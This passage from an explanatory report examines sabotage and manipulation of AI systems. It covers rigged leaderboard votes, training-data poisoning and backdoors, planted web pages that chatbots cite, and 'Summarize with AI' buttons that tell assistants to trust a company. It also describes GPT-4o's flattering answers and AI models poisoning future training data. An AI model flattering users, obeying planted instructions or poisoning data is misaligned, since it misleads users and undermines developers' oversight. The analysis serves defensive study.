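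The company's checks also failed, partly because they relied on the same kind of evidence. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released it. Saboteurs who corrupted ratings on a large scale might likewise affect both the training and the test meant to catch the problem.

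The GPT-4o case is the best evidence that ratings can change a model the public uses, but it doesn't show that a small group could do it. A large number of people rated GPT-4o sincerely, and many of them favoured flattering answers without any coordination, because most people enjoy praise. Protesters would have to create a similar bias on purpose and outweigh everyone else's honest ratings. The damage was also brief. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

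### Votes on a public leaderboard

Saboteurs could also try to damage a model's reputation through Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The site calculates scores from these votes with the same kind of formula that reward models use. A rigged vote changes the ranking, but it affects the model itself only if a developer also trains on the votes.

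Model anonymity is the main obstacle to rigging a voting-based leaderboard, but it is a weak one. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that simple software could recognise a chosen model from the words it used, with more than 95% accuracy for most models they tested. When they simulated rigged votes on a copy of the site's past data, it took 557 votes to push the top model down to second place and 3,127 to raise the fifth-placed model to first.

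Those figures don't include most of the interactions an attacker would need. The site picks models almost at random from a long list, so an attacker has to ask many questions before the target model appears. The 557 votes required about 35,000 interactions, and the 3,127 votes about 206,000. Huang and colleagues estimate that the attack would cost $440 if the site had no defences, but it already had some, including bot detection. They also discuss giving little or no weight to repeated prompts, which would add about $2.20 per interaction, or $77,000 for 35,000 interactions.

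*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method, which uses every vote the attacker casts. Because all the scores are connected, a vote against a rival just ahead of a model helps that model even when it isn't one of the two on screen. In a simulation based on 1.7 million past votes, about 27,000 rigged votes raised one model by 15 places. According to the paper, hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking, which is plausible where neighbouring models have nearly equal scores.

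Min and colleagues tested several defences, which worked only partly. At the strictest setting, discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results reduced a typical gain from about ten places to six or seven. In these tests the model started around 92nd out of 129, where a gain of a few places matters little.

Both teams worked on copies of the data to avoid disturbing the real ranking. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. That statement is nearly two years old and couldn't have covered attempts that the site failed to notice. The stakes have also risen, as the site, now called Arena, has a paid evaluation service that has reached $100 million in annualised revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

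Vote rigging makes more sense for a company's rivals than for opponents of AI in general, because pushing one model down a ranking moves another up. Someone who voted at random to spoil the whole ranking would mostly shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. Vote rigging could still appeal to protesters with a grudge against one company.

### Whether protesters have corrupted ratings

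There is no publicly known organised campaign by opponents of AI to corrupt ratings. Researchers ran the experiments above, and the ordinary users whose feedback made GPT-4o worse meant no harm.

A campaign of dishonest ratings could have escaped notice, because the Reddit search by Zhang and colleagues would have missed most of them and only the company can see a thumbs-down. But a large campaign would need to recruit people, probably in public, as r/poisonai did. The lack of any such appeal is fairly good evidence against a large campaign, but much weaker evidence against individuals giving dishonest ratings on their own.

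Protesters might also decide that corrupting feedback isn't worth the effort. They would have to use the chatbot regularly, which many of them refuse to do on principle. They would also never find out whether the company had trained on their ratings, whereas they could take a screenshot of a hoax that appeared in a search answer.

Organised users have influenced OpenAI, but they acted openly and were admirers of a chatbot. *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of people posted petitions and protests within hours of GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o in August 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within days to keep the old model for paying customers. This was temporary, and by February 2026 users were again protesting against GPT-4o's retirement.

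## How AI companies protect their data

AI companies publish very little about how they deal with poisoned data. Researchers have tested some of the usual defences, so outsiders can work out what those would catch, but it is much harder to tell which of them a particular company uses.

### What companies disclose

European law requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content it used for training, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a model released in September and trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Some of that text came from Common Crawl, the public archive that has stored pages from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain. OpenAI reports removing duplicates and filtering for quality and safety, but doesn't mention poisoning. It wrote "N/A" in the form's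 optional box for other information about data processing.

Companies have to disclose little on the form, which comes from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Maynard, who has analysed it, calls it "deliberately modest" because companies mostly tick broad size bands and yes-or-no boxes. Unsurprisingly, it leaves out security, since the Commission designed it largely to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

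California also requires companies to describe their training data. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were general and left out details that companies consider commercially sensitive. Johnston complains in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic's filing looked as though a chatbot had written all of it.

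System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, add almost nothing about how they protect their data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about filtering training data, and the only purpose it gives is reducing personal information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long but has one paragraph on the subject, which mentions deduplication, "classification" and "due diligence" without explaining the last two. Google's model cards for Gemini list similar steps in a sentence or two. Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models described its filters in much more detail.

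Companies have said a little more to reporters. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, from January 2025, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company knew of efforts to disrupt crawlers and designed its systems "to be resilient". No other AI company answered Ars Technica's questions. The article also cites a 2024 report by Laxmi Korada, a director at Microsoft, who wrote that all the leading companies had developed countermeasures against poisoning and that OpenAI was especially good at spotting early signs of it. His report is the clearest public statement that such defences exist, but it is old, and Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI. OpenAI gave no technical detail when it described Glaze and Nightshade as "abuse", and no leading company appears to have explained how it handles Poison Fountain.

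Outsiders have to infer how well companies protect their data, and they disagree. TechRadar argues that poisoning is hard because companies filter, clean and review their data long before training. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) says that a few hundred bad files can easily escape detection in large, varied datasets. Both may be right, since TechRadar's point applies best to large amounts of junk data and Anand's to backdoors.

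### Choosing sources and limiting crawlers

A company can avoid much poisoned data by using sources that protesters can't reach. OpenAI gets some of its data from partners and private suppliers, works with professionals who create examples, and generates more data with its earlier models. Anthropic finds people through data-work platforms to choose between answers, so a protester who wanted to corrupt those choices would first have to get the work. Contributors may try to spoil even a licensed source, as some did in the Stack Overflow protest, but in that case the site restored the answers.

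The public still supplies much of the data. Besides web pages, OpenAI may train on people's conversations with ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, depending on their privacy settings.

Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet, reportedly from the contractor Surge AI, of websites that gig workers were to use or avoid while helping to fine-tune Claude. A list of trusted websites would keep a hobbyist's false page out of a small fine-tuning set, but it would be far too restrictive for pretraining, which needs trillions of tokens.

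Limits on crawling deal with tarpits fairly well, but a limit for each website isn't always enough. In 2024, OpenAI's crawler got stuck in a content farm that the writer John Levine had built as an experiment from billions of connected single-page websites. 404 Media's *OpenAI Training Bot Crawls 'World's Lamest Content Farm' 3 Million Times* reports that the crawler made 3 million requests in one day. Because almost every page was a separate website, the crawler would have had to recognise that the sites belonged together for a limit to work.

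OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their crawlers follow robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a site crawlers should avoid. This keeps the crawlers out of tarpits placed only in those parts of a site, but not out of every tarpit. Zhang and colleagues found that the public Nepenthes site asks crawlers to avoid only its download folders, so a crawler that follows robots.txt can still enter the tarpit. Poison Fountain's server returns generated material for any request, even one for robots.txt, which should make the server easy to recognise.

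Crawlers that identify themselves are also easier to deceive. Anthropic says that website owners can easily identify its crawler, and OpenAI publishes the names and network addresses of its crawlers. Owners can then block these crawlers, but they can also show them false pages while people see the real ones. A company could detect this by fetching some pages again as an ordinary visitor and comparing the results, but that would undermine the transparency it promises.

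Once a company knows that a website serves poisoned data, it can exclude the site from its training data. OpenAI already uses a US government list of notorious piracy sites to help decide which domains to leave out for copyright reasons. It could block poisoning sites with much the same software, though it hasn't said whether it does.

### Duplicates and quality scores

Deduplication removes pages that are identical or nearly identical. It works well against sabotage that repeats the same text, such as a hoax pasted onto hundreds of websites. It removed most of the stored pages from the home-made tarpit that Zhang and colleagues studied, but only 16 of the 525 from Nepenthes and Poison Fountain. It would also miss most of a campaign like the rabies hoax, in which people retold one false story in their own words.

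Learned quality filters can score poisoned text higher than ordinary pages when the poison imitates a respectable kind of writing. One filter that rates how educational a page is gave Poison Fountain's text an average score of 1.21 and ordinary pages from the FineWeb dataset 1.14. The difference is small, but a filter would have to score the poison much lower to be a useful defence.

Filters can also select by subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a multi-stage pipeline that removes text about topics with dangerous uses, so that a model never learns about them. Detecting false statements is a different problem, because a filter can identify a page as being about viruses without checking whether its statements are true. Removing every subject on which someone has published falsehoods would leave a company with very little training data.

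Backdoors are even harder to filter. Zhang and colleagues tested film reviews with and without a rare trigger word, and a filter for improbable wording accepted the reviews with the trigger at a rate 3.4 percentage points lower than the clean versions. The filter would remove only a small fraction of the poison, and none of the three public text pipelines they reproduced includes it.

Image collections need their own detectors. These have detected Nightshade very well in laboratory tests, but no company has said that it uses one.

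### Checking where data came from

The simplest way to check a file's origin is to compare it with a fingerprint of the file taken earlier. This would stop the $60 attack on image collections, but it can't detect a page that was already false when the company first saw it, as is usual in protest sabotage.

Records of where training data came from are more useful for finding poison afterwards, because a company can search them by web address and date even though Poison Fountain's text constantly changes. Once the company learns that a website was serving poison, it can remove everything it collected from that site.

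Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes recording all training data in a way that nobody can secretly alter. Its author, judging from outside the companies, suspects that the leading ones don't yet do this and rely on testing the finished model. The research note is mainly about employees, foreign governments and AI systems that might give a future model hidden loyalties. Secure records would stop such attackers from adding data unnoticed, but a protester's web page would be recorded like any other page.

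An Anthropic report on sabotage risks has a similar emphasis. It lists poisoning the training data of future models as one way an AI model might do harm. Companies' published work on poisoning focuses on attackers with far better access than the members of r/poisonai have.

### Running code and checking facts

Only checks of the content itself can separate well-written falsehoods from the truth. For code, the easiest check is whether the functions and packages a program uses exist, but this would do little against Poison Fountain. Among Python programs that used the language's standard library, 3.4% of the poisoned ones referred to something that isn't in it, compared with 3.8% of real ones. Of all the poisoned code that researchers examined by hand, 57.9% misused functions that do exist.

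Running the code would catch more, but a program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. A test would catch the poisoned program that saved blanks instead of values only if it saved a value and checked that it came back. Meta used tests of this kind on programming examples that its own models wrote for Llama 3. Such tests are much harder to apply to code from the web, which often comes without tests and needs other software to run.

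A company could have a language model check every page of its text for errors, at a high but not absurd cost. *Behold Mythos!* gives the price of Claude Fable 5 as $10 per million input tokens, so reading 10 trillion tokens would cost $100 million, plus the cost of the model's output. A small model at an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens could read the same text for $1 million, and a company pays less than list price to use its own models.

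Accuracy is probably the bigger obstacle, as it was for the six models that Zhang and colleagues tried. A stronger model would easily detect a false claim that the Astros play in Fort Worth, but it may be unable to check a claim about an obscure beetle or last week's events. Fact-checking is therefore weakest on rare subjects, where a small amount of poisoned data can have the most effect.

### Trial runs and tests before release

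Developers can also test new data by training a small or partly trained model on it before using it in the main model. For Llama 3, Meta took a half-trained model, finished its training on a mixture that was 30% new data, and checked whether its scores improved. A test like this would expose a source that was mostly rubbish.

A trial on a small sample is much less likely to find scattered poison. If a dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, a trial on 1% of it would include about two or three of them, and in the 250-document study even 100 weren't enough to plant the backdoor. The trial model would therefore behave normally, while the full model might not. General noise makes up the same share of the sample as of the whole dataset, but even 5% random noise made a model only very slightly worse in an earlier experiment. The effect of a smaller share could easily be indistinguishable from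 the ordinary differences between training runs.

Tests of the finished model have the same strengths and weaknesses. If poisoning had made a model noticeably worse at mathematics or programming, the company would almost certainly see it in the scores. It would probably miss one false claim the model had learned about a minor subject, because nobody would think to test for it. Backdoors are even harder to find because there are so many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and a trigger can be longer than two words. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Anthropic expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

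OpenAI now requires models like GPT-6 Astra to pass behavioural tests before its staff can use them widely. The tests look for problems such as exceeding permissions, but OpenAI acknowledges that a model that passes may still be unreliable in other settings. Forethought proposes research into a more direct approach to backdoors, which is not yet an established defence. The developer would plant several triggers of its own and train the model to ignore them, hoping that it would also ignore unknown ones.

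Filtering the training data also doesn't protect a chatbot from false pages it looks up while answering, such as the hot dog page Schneier describes. OpenAI does publish results on a related problem, instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material to take control of an AI agent. On its internal test, the share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79% for Astra, making failures about 18 times rarer. But a page can state something false without giving any instructions, so a model that resists every attack in that test can still repeat the false claim.

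### Returning to an earlier version

If poisoned data gets past every other defense, a company can restore a version of the model from before the damage. This works best when the damage happens late in training. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o after ratings helped make the model too flattering.

Anthropic saves snapshots of its models during training, so it could also undo part of pretraining by returning to an earlier snapshot. It hasn't said that it has ever done this to undo poisoning. Snapshots also help less if the poisoned documents are spread evenly through the data. If there were 250 of them, a model would have seen about 125 by halfway through training, so the only completely clean snapshot might be from near the beginning.

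### Why publicity helps defenders

When the people behind a poisoning tool recruit in public, companies can read the tool's documentation, block the addresses it mentions and generate as many examples as they need to train a detector. Zhang and colleagues, who found their sources through Reddit, recommend that developers use public recruitment posts as a warning sign, because this works even when the poisoned text looks normal.

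The method takes some effort, since the researchers had to sift through 173 possible addresses to find the eight they studied. It also misses website owners who keep quiet about passing on Poison Fountain's output. They serve it from their own sites, so blocking the project's server doesn't block those sites.

The company can inspect data months after collecting it, using better tools. Anyone trying to remove an image cloak has the same advantage.

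One reason to publish research on attacks is to spur others to protect their models. The UK AI Security Institute gave this reason for publicising the 250-document study, which Anthropic also publicised. There is a stronger case for keeping defences secret. Forethought points out that attackers who know exactly how a filter works can keep adjusting their data until it passes, and suggests that companies might restrict that information. Some of the companies' silence may therefore be sensible, but they could say whether they check for poisoning and how often they find it without revealing their methods.

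### Official guidance and legal duties

Governments mostly recommend checking the origin of data. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks that publishers of web datasets supply fingerprints of their files so that developers can detect changes. In May 2025, the National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, track where data came from, verify it before use and protect it with digital signatures.

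This is good advice against intruders who tamper with a dataset, but it is less relevant to protest sabotage, because a signature proves only who published a page and that nobody has changed it since. A protester could sign a page of false claims about bicycle brakes, and the signature would still be valid. Neither document is binding on AI companies in general.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data, which it calls data poisoning. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, but a general chatbot doesn't automatically count as one. The requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone it.

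All providers of general-purpose models must publish the training summary, and those with the most powerful models must also ensure adequate cybersecurity. Neither rule requires companies to tell the public how much poisoned data they have found.

### Evidence from the models' progress

AI companies disclose little about how they protect their data, but their models' performance provides some indirect evidence. Nepenthes had started by January 2025, and Poison Fountain and r/poisonai by January 2026. OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra continued until May 2026, and some of the model's other data dates from as late as August. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* nevertheless reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Newer models set further records in November.

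AI companies have repeatedly improved on their earlier results, which is strong evidence that sabotage campaigns have not done large, general damage to leading models.

Astra's success is much weaker evidence against small effects. Nobody can compare Astra with an identical model trained without poisoned data, and better training methods could easily hide a slight loss. The campaigns were recent, too. OpenAI's crawled data goes back to about 2013, so at most a few months of it could contain anything from Poison Fountain. A model with high scores in mathematics could still have learned falsehoods about obscure subjects or contain backdoors that nobody has triggered. Astra produces only text, so its success doesn't show whether Nightshade has harmed an image generator.

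The records also do not show that the companies' defences work. Researchers have traced so little poisoned data to public archives that a model would probably have performed just as well if its developer had not filtered any of it out.

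## How protest sabotage differs from manipulation for profit

Companies that want AI systems to recommend their products use some of the same methods as protesters, such as planting text where a system will find it and hoping that the system repeats it. But a company wants customers to believe the answer, while many protesters want the system to work worse or look foolish. Researchers have studied commercial manipulation more directly, partly because it's easy to count how often an invented restaurant appears in a system's answers.

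### Promotional posts on Reddit

In 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The moderators said companies selling these treatments had been secretly flooding the forum with posts for AI chatbots to pick up, 404 Media reports. Marketers call this AI-engine or generative engine optimisation, which means writing and placing text so that AI systems will quote it.

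404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes one example. Someone posing as an ordinary member asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After other people replied, the poster added a link to the app, saying people kept asking about it. A moderator believed the app's makers were behind the post and had used bots to write some of the comments.

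Moderators can see suspicious posting patterns, but not who paid for the posts. The case is good evidence that companies are trying to influence chatbots through Reddit, but it doesn't show that any chatbot changed its advice.

### The Cornell Tech simulation

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested whether such posts could work on deep-research agents, which answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with sources. An outsider can't predict the searches, but the same public pages keep turning up. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products. A seller could therefore add text to a page that agents already use, without knowing what anyone will ask.

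The team ran 176 questions on 11 subjects, such as antivirus software and dating apps, through three open research agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each agent and subject, the researchers chose the page of user-written content that came up most often. Their software added about 13 words to the search engine's short preview of that page before the agent read it. The added words recommended something that didn't exist, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin called Sol Azteca. The team simulated the attack because it considered posting the text on the real web unethical.

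The altered preview reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. When it did, the report mentioned the invented product or business 38% to 51% of the time. Across all runs, the success rate was 22% to 37%. Altering three pages instead of one raised it to between 33% and 46%.

A real seller can't make a search engine put a new comment in its preview. In a more realistic test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of whole Reddit threads, and the invented product or service appeared in 18% to 31% of reports. That result still depends on moderators leaving the comment up. The subject also made a big difference. Agents that saw the altered preview recommended an invented roadside-assistance service at least 45% of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency no more than 30% of the time.

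404 Media linked the results to ChatGPT and Google's AI search, but the team couldn't run the attack on commercial agents and could only count the sources those agents cited. User-written sites supplied 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much less exposed, although an agent can also use pages it doesn't cite.

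Ignoring user-written sites altogether would stop this attack. When the researchers did this with one agent, an automatic quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though they suspect the score misses much of what such sites contribute. Filtering out strange wording would backfire because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts.

### Tests on live search services

Thomas Germain, the BBC reporter whose hot dog page fooled chatbots within a day, wasn't selling anything or protesting against AI. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he explains that a search expert had described companies doing the same thing, and that a silly example seemed a good way to draw attention to it. The page fooled Google's AI tools and ChatGPT but not Claude, according to the account Schneier quotes. After some answers suggested it might be a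 joke, Germain added a line saying it wasn't satire, and the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

The trick was easy because there were no reliable pages about hot-dog-eating contests between technology reporters. Researchers use the term "data void" for a subject on which a search finds little or no reliable material. A Business Insider reporter later tried to take the title with her own page. Germain thinks she failed mainly because the BBC article and several blogs had by then repeated the original claim.

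To measure how often this works, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published one page for each of 56 data voids and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted pages appeared in 31% of responses, nearly always as a cited source. Only about a quarter of the responses that used or cited a planted page carried a warning.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ten AI search services by posting articles on websites that the services often cite. Eight services cited an invented concept within a week. Once a service had started citing the articles, an average of 32.2% of its answers repeated their distinctive claims. Only three services cited an invented product, and 4.7% of their answers after that repeated the claims about it. A service can therefore cite a promotional article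 without repeating its claims. But when the team repeated the test with ten other invented subjects, planted details appeared in 28.8% of all answers.

The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. The firm published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, was citing one of them and repeating its claims. This single purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often it does.

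### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Some companies try to influence what a user's AI assistant remembers. Microsoft (2026) found websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already typed in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations.

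Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies in 60 days of checking links in email traffic. All were real businesses, including a security firm. Free software for making the buttons was available. Microsoft reports that the requests' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour in its own Copilot. It gives no success rate, and its examples of people losing money or receiving bad advice are hypothetical.

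This method affects only people who click the button, and they can delete the saved instruction, so it is a poor way to damage an AI system as a whole. It could still work for a company, which may need to persuade only a few good customers.

### State propaganda

Governments also try to influence chatbots, usually to spread a political message rather than to sell something or make the system worse. Russia's Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get into training data rather than to reach human readers, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers filtered the network out. The paper cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of responses. But Guerra and colleagues cite other work that attributes Kremlin-linked sites in chatbots' answers to data voids, not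 to the volume of propaganda. The evidence that state media affect training is stronger. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found material scripted by the Chinese state in training datasets, and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The second finding is only a correlation, and much of the state material was probably written for citizens long before chatbots existed.

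### Protest and profit compared

The table compares typical cases and shows whether each contrast rests on data or on reasoning.

| | Profit | Protest | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended effect | A favourable answer | A worse system, an embarrassing answer or more expensive training data | Data: planted texts and stated aims |
| Target | Product searches and assistants' memory | Mostly crawlers and training data, sometimes search | Data: observed cases and Reddit posts |
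| Secrecy | The client needs it, but the agency advertises | Recruiters need publicity, but participants may need secrecy | Part data, part reasoning |
| Money and skill | Cheap paid services and free software | Free tools and volunteers | Data |
| Measure of success | Mentions in answers, then sales | Screenshots of hoaxes, but rarely any measure of damage from training | Data for mentions, reasoning for the rest |
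| Persistence | Continues while it pays | Continues while people stay angry or amused | Reasoning |
| What would stop it | Costs that exceed the returns | Depends on the grievance | Mostly reasoning |

A protester can start a campaign with little or no money. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers of AI-search marketing, with advertised entry prices in the English-speaking market of $29 to $2,500 a month, but Germain spent nothing, and a protester could also afford the $14 service. Money helps more in keeping a campaign going, because a paid agency can replace deleted posts every month. Volunteers may lose interest, though some will carry on out of principle long after a company would have given up.

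A larger difference is that sellers usually need to change much less than protesters do. A supplement company can succeed by changing the answer to one question about an obscure compound. Someone who wants to make a chatbot generally worse has to affect thousands of subjects, including many on which the web is full of good information. Liu and colleagues also posted about a subject that was already widely discussed. Only three of the ten services cited the posts, and after that only 3.5% of their answers repeated the planted claims. The researchers caution that the subjects differed in other ways too, but the result supports the idea that existing information makes an answer harder to change.

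Protesters can use the same method as commercial manipulators to make an AI system give an absurd answer about something nobody else has written about, as r/poisonai did with its rabies hoax. They can't expect the method to ruin answers about ordinary medicine or arithmetic, and it doesn't change the underlying model.

Sellers also get quicker feedback. Most of the providers that Liu and colleagues surveyed offer to monitor AI answers for mentions of their clients, so a client can drop a method that fails. A protester who serves false text to crawlers may never learn whether any company trained on it. The number of crawler visits is a poor measure of success because it doesn't show whether the text was used.

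### Whether the system has to stay trusted

In theory, sellers need people to trust AI systems, because a planted recommendation is useless if nobody believes it. Consistent with this, the buttons that Microsoft found were meant to make assistants treat companies as reliable sources, not to make them malfunction. The Cornell Tech researchers also assumed, rather than found, that an attacker doesn't want to make the rest of the report worse.

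However, sellers can destroy the trust they need, because each company gets the full benefit of its own planted recommendation while the loss of trust is spread over everyone who uses or advertises through the system. If enough companies do this, people may stop believing what chatbots say about products. Germain already advises against relying on AI for product recommendations. Sellers could therefore cause some of the damage that protesters want, although no study has compared how much each group has reduced public trust.

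Some manipulation for profit doesn't depend on lasting trust in the AI system. A fraudster may need a victim to believe only one answer, and an AI company could profit if people lost faith in a competitor's model.

Protesters vary more than profit-seekers in how much they want people to trust AI. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous welcomes any loss of trust. An artist who wants to be paid for training data has a reason to want AI companies to keep their customers, because a company with no customers can't buy many licences. Even a hoaxer depends on some trust, since a ridiculous answer is embarrassing only if people expected a sensible one.

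A company can treat recent models' high scores on its own tests as evidence against widespread sabotage, but it can learn almost nothing from them about commercial manipulation, which can succeed by distorting only the targeted answers.

### Publicity and secrecy

Advertisers have good reason to hide their involvement, because readers will discount an enthusiastic Reddit comment if they know a company wrote it, and moderators may delete it. The peptide app's suspected promoter posed as a patient, and the companies in Microsoft's report hid their instructions behind a helpful-looking button. The marketing firm that Liu and colleagues hired used accounts with a history of posts for unrelated businesses. The firms that sell these services, by contrast, have to advertise to find clients, so defenders can buy a campaign and study it, as Liu and colleagues did.

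Protesters gain more from being noticed than people who manipulate AI for profit do, because news coverage made the rabies hoax an effective demonstration. But publicity also gives companies addresses to block, as it did for Poison Fountain, and it can fill the data void that made a hoax possible. Within a few weeks of Germain publishing his page, a commenter on Schneier's blog posted an answer from the chatbot Grok that described the contest as deliberately fake. The Business Insider reporter's failure suggests that coverage can also strengthen the original claim. These two anecdotes don't show which effect is more common.

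Protesters don't always want publicity for themselves. Workers who give their employers useless documents have good reason to keep quiet, and so do website owners who serve poisoned data to crawlers. The usual contrast between open protesters and secretive companies therefore applies more to campaigns than to the individuals who take part.

Secrecy also makes motives hard to identify from outside. Liu and colleagues warn against labelling a page as paid promotion without other evidence, because ordinary marketing can look the same. A false page about a product could come from a rival, a protester or a reporter. An AI company doesn't need to know which one wrote it to keep the page from affecting answers, but it does if it hopes to persuade the author to stop.

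### What would make them stop

Companies will probably stop manipulating AI answers when doing so loses them money. Search engines can make manipulation less profitable by removing offenders from their results. Google clarified on 15 May that its existing spam rules cover attempts to manipulate its generative AI responses (PPC Land, 2026). Ticong (2026), in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, connects this clarification to the BBC's investigation.

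A real business could lose a lot of money if it lost its place in Google's results. A protester who had set up a website only for a hoax would lose little, though the hoax would be harder to find. The threat should therefore deter companies more than protesters, but this is an inference, not a measured effect. Liu and colleagues ran most of their tests in March and April 2026, before the clarification, so their results can't show whether it changed anyone's behaviour.

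Payment or consent might end some artists' protests. Nightshade's makers say they want to make licences more attractive than unlicensed copying, which implies that a fair licence would remove much of the reason to poison images. But a deal with a website may not satisfy the people who wrote its content, as the Stack Overflow protest showed. Other artists may refuse to license their work at any price because they don't want a machine to imitate it.

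Paying for training data would do even less to satisfy workers who fear losing their jobs. They might stop the sabotage if their employer credibly promised to keep them on, or let them decide how it used their knowledge. Neither would satisfy Poison Fountain's members, who regard machine intelligence itself as a threat. They would presumably want companies to stop building it, or at least to provide strong evidence that it was safe.

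These predictions rest on what protesters say they want. No one has published the results of asking a group of saboteurs what would make them stop, or of checking whether sabotage fell after a company offered to pay people or ask for their consent. People may also have several grievances, so an illustrator who started using Nightshade over copyright might keep using it after getting a licence because clients were still replacing illustrators with AI.

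## Whether such sabotage is lawful or justified

There appears to be no public record of a prosecution or lawsuit over protest sabotage of an AI model, so anyone assessing its legality has to rely on statutes, loosely similar cases and scholars' predictions.

### What computer-misuse law requires

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) identifies two of its offences as the most relevant to attacks on AI. One is obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner allows. The other is knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a system, which describes a poisoned model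 fairly well.

The access offence is unlikely to apply to someone who posts false material. The law firm Proskauer notes that the Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading of the offence in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Under the narrow reading that Siva Kumar and colleagues describe, a person has to get past a technical barrier, which posting doesn't require.

The damage offence is a bigger risk. Siva Kumar and colleagues (2020) think that people who poison a system through its feedback channel, as users did with Microsoft's Tay, probably commit it. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues are less sure in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018). They imagine a lender that asks internet users to rate behaviour as risky or cautious, and teenagers who submit thousands of pictures of skateboarders rated as cautious. The teenagers have arguably planted a flaw in the system, but they also did what the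 lender invited them to do. Calo and colleagues compare them to a gambler who won by pressing a faulty poker machine's buttons in a particular order, which a court declined to treat as hacking. The comparison suggests that Siva Kumar and colleagues are too confident, at least where a company asks the public for input.

A prosecutor or company would also have to show at least $5,000 of damage, or a more serious harm such as a threat to public health. Damage of that size would be difficult to show if someone had poisoned only a few pages among trillions of words of training data, although a company might count the cost of investigating them toward the $5,000.

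Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader in one respect. Section 3 covers anyone who does something they know is unauthorised and either intends to impair a program or the reliability of data, or is reckless about doing so. A British protester therefore couldn't escape liability just by saying that the damage was a side effect.

In 2024 it was still unclear how the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applied to systems like ChatGPT. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, describes a call by 23 AI experts for legal protection for researchers because of this uncertainty. *Zero Day Delivery* (2024), a law note about attacks on military logistics software, urges Congress to amend the Act.

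### Cloaking one's own published images

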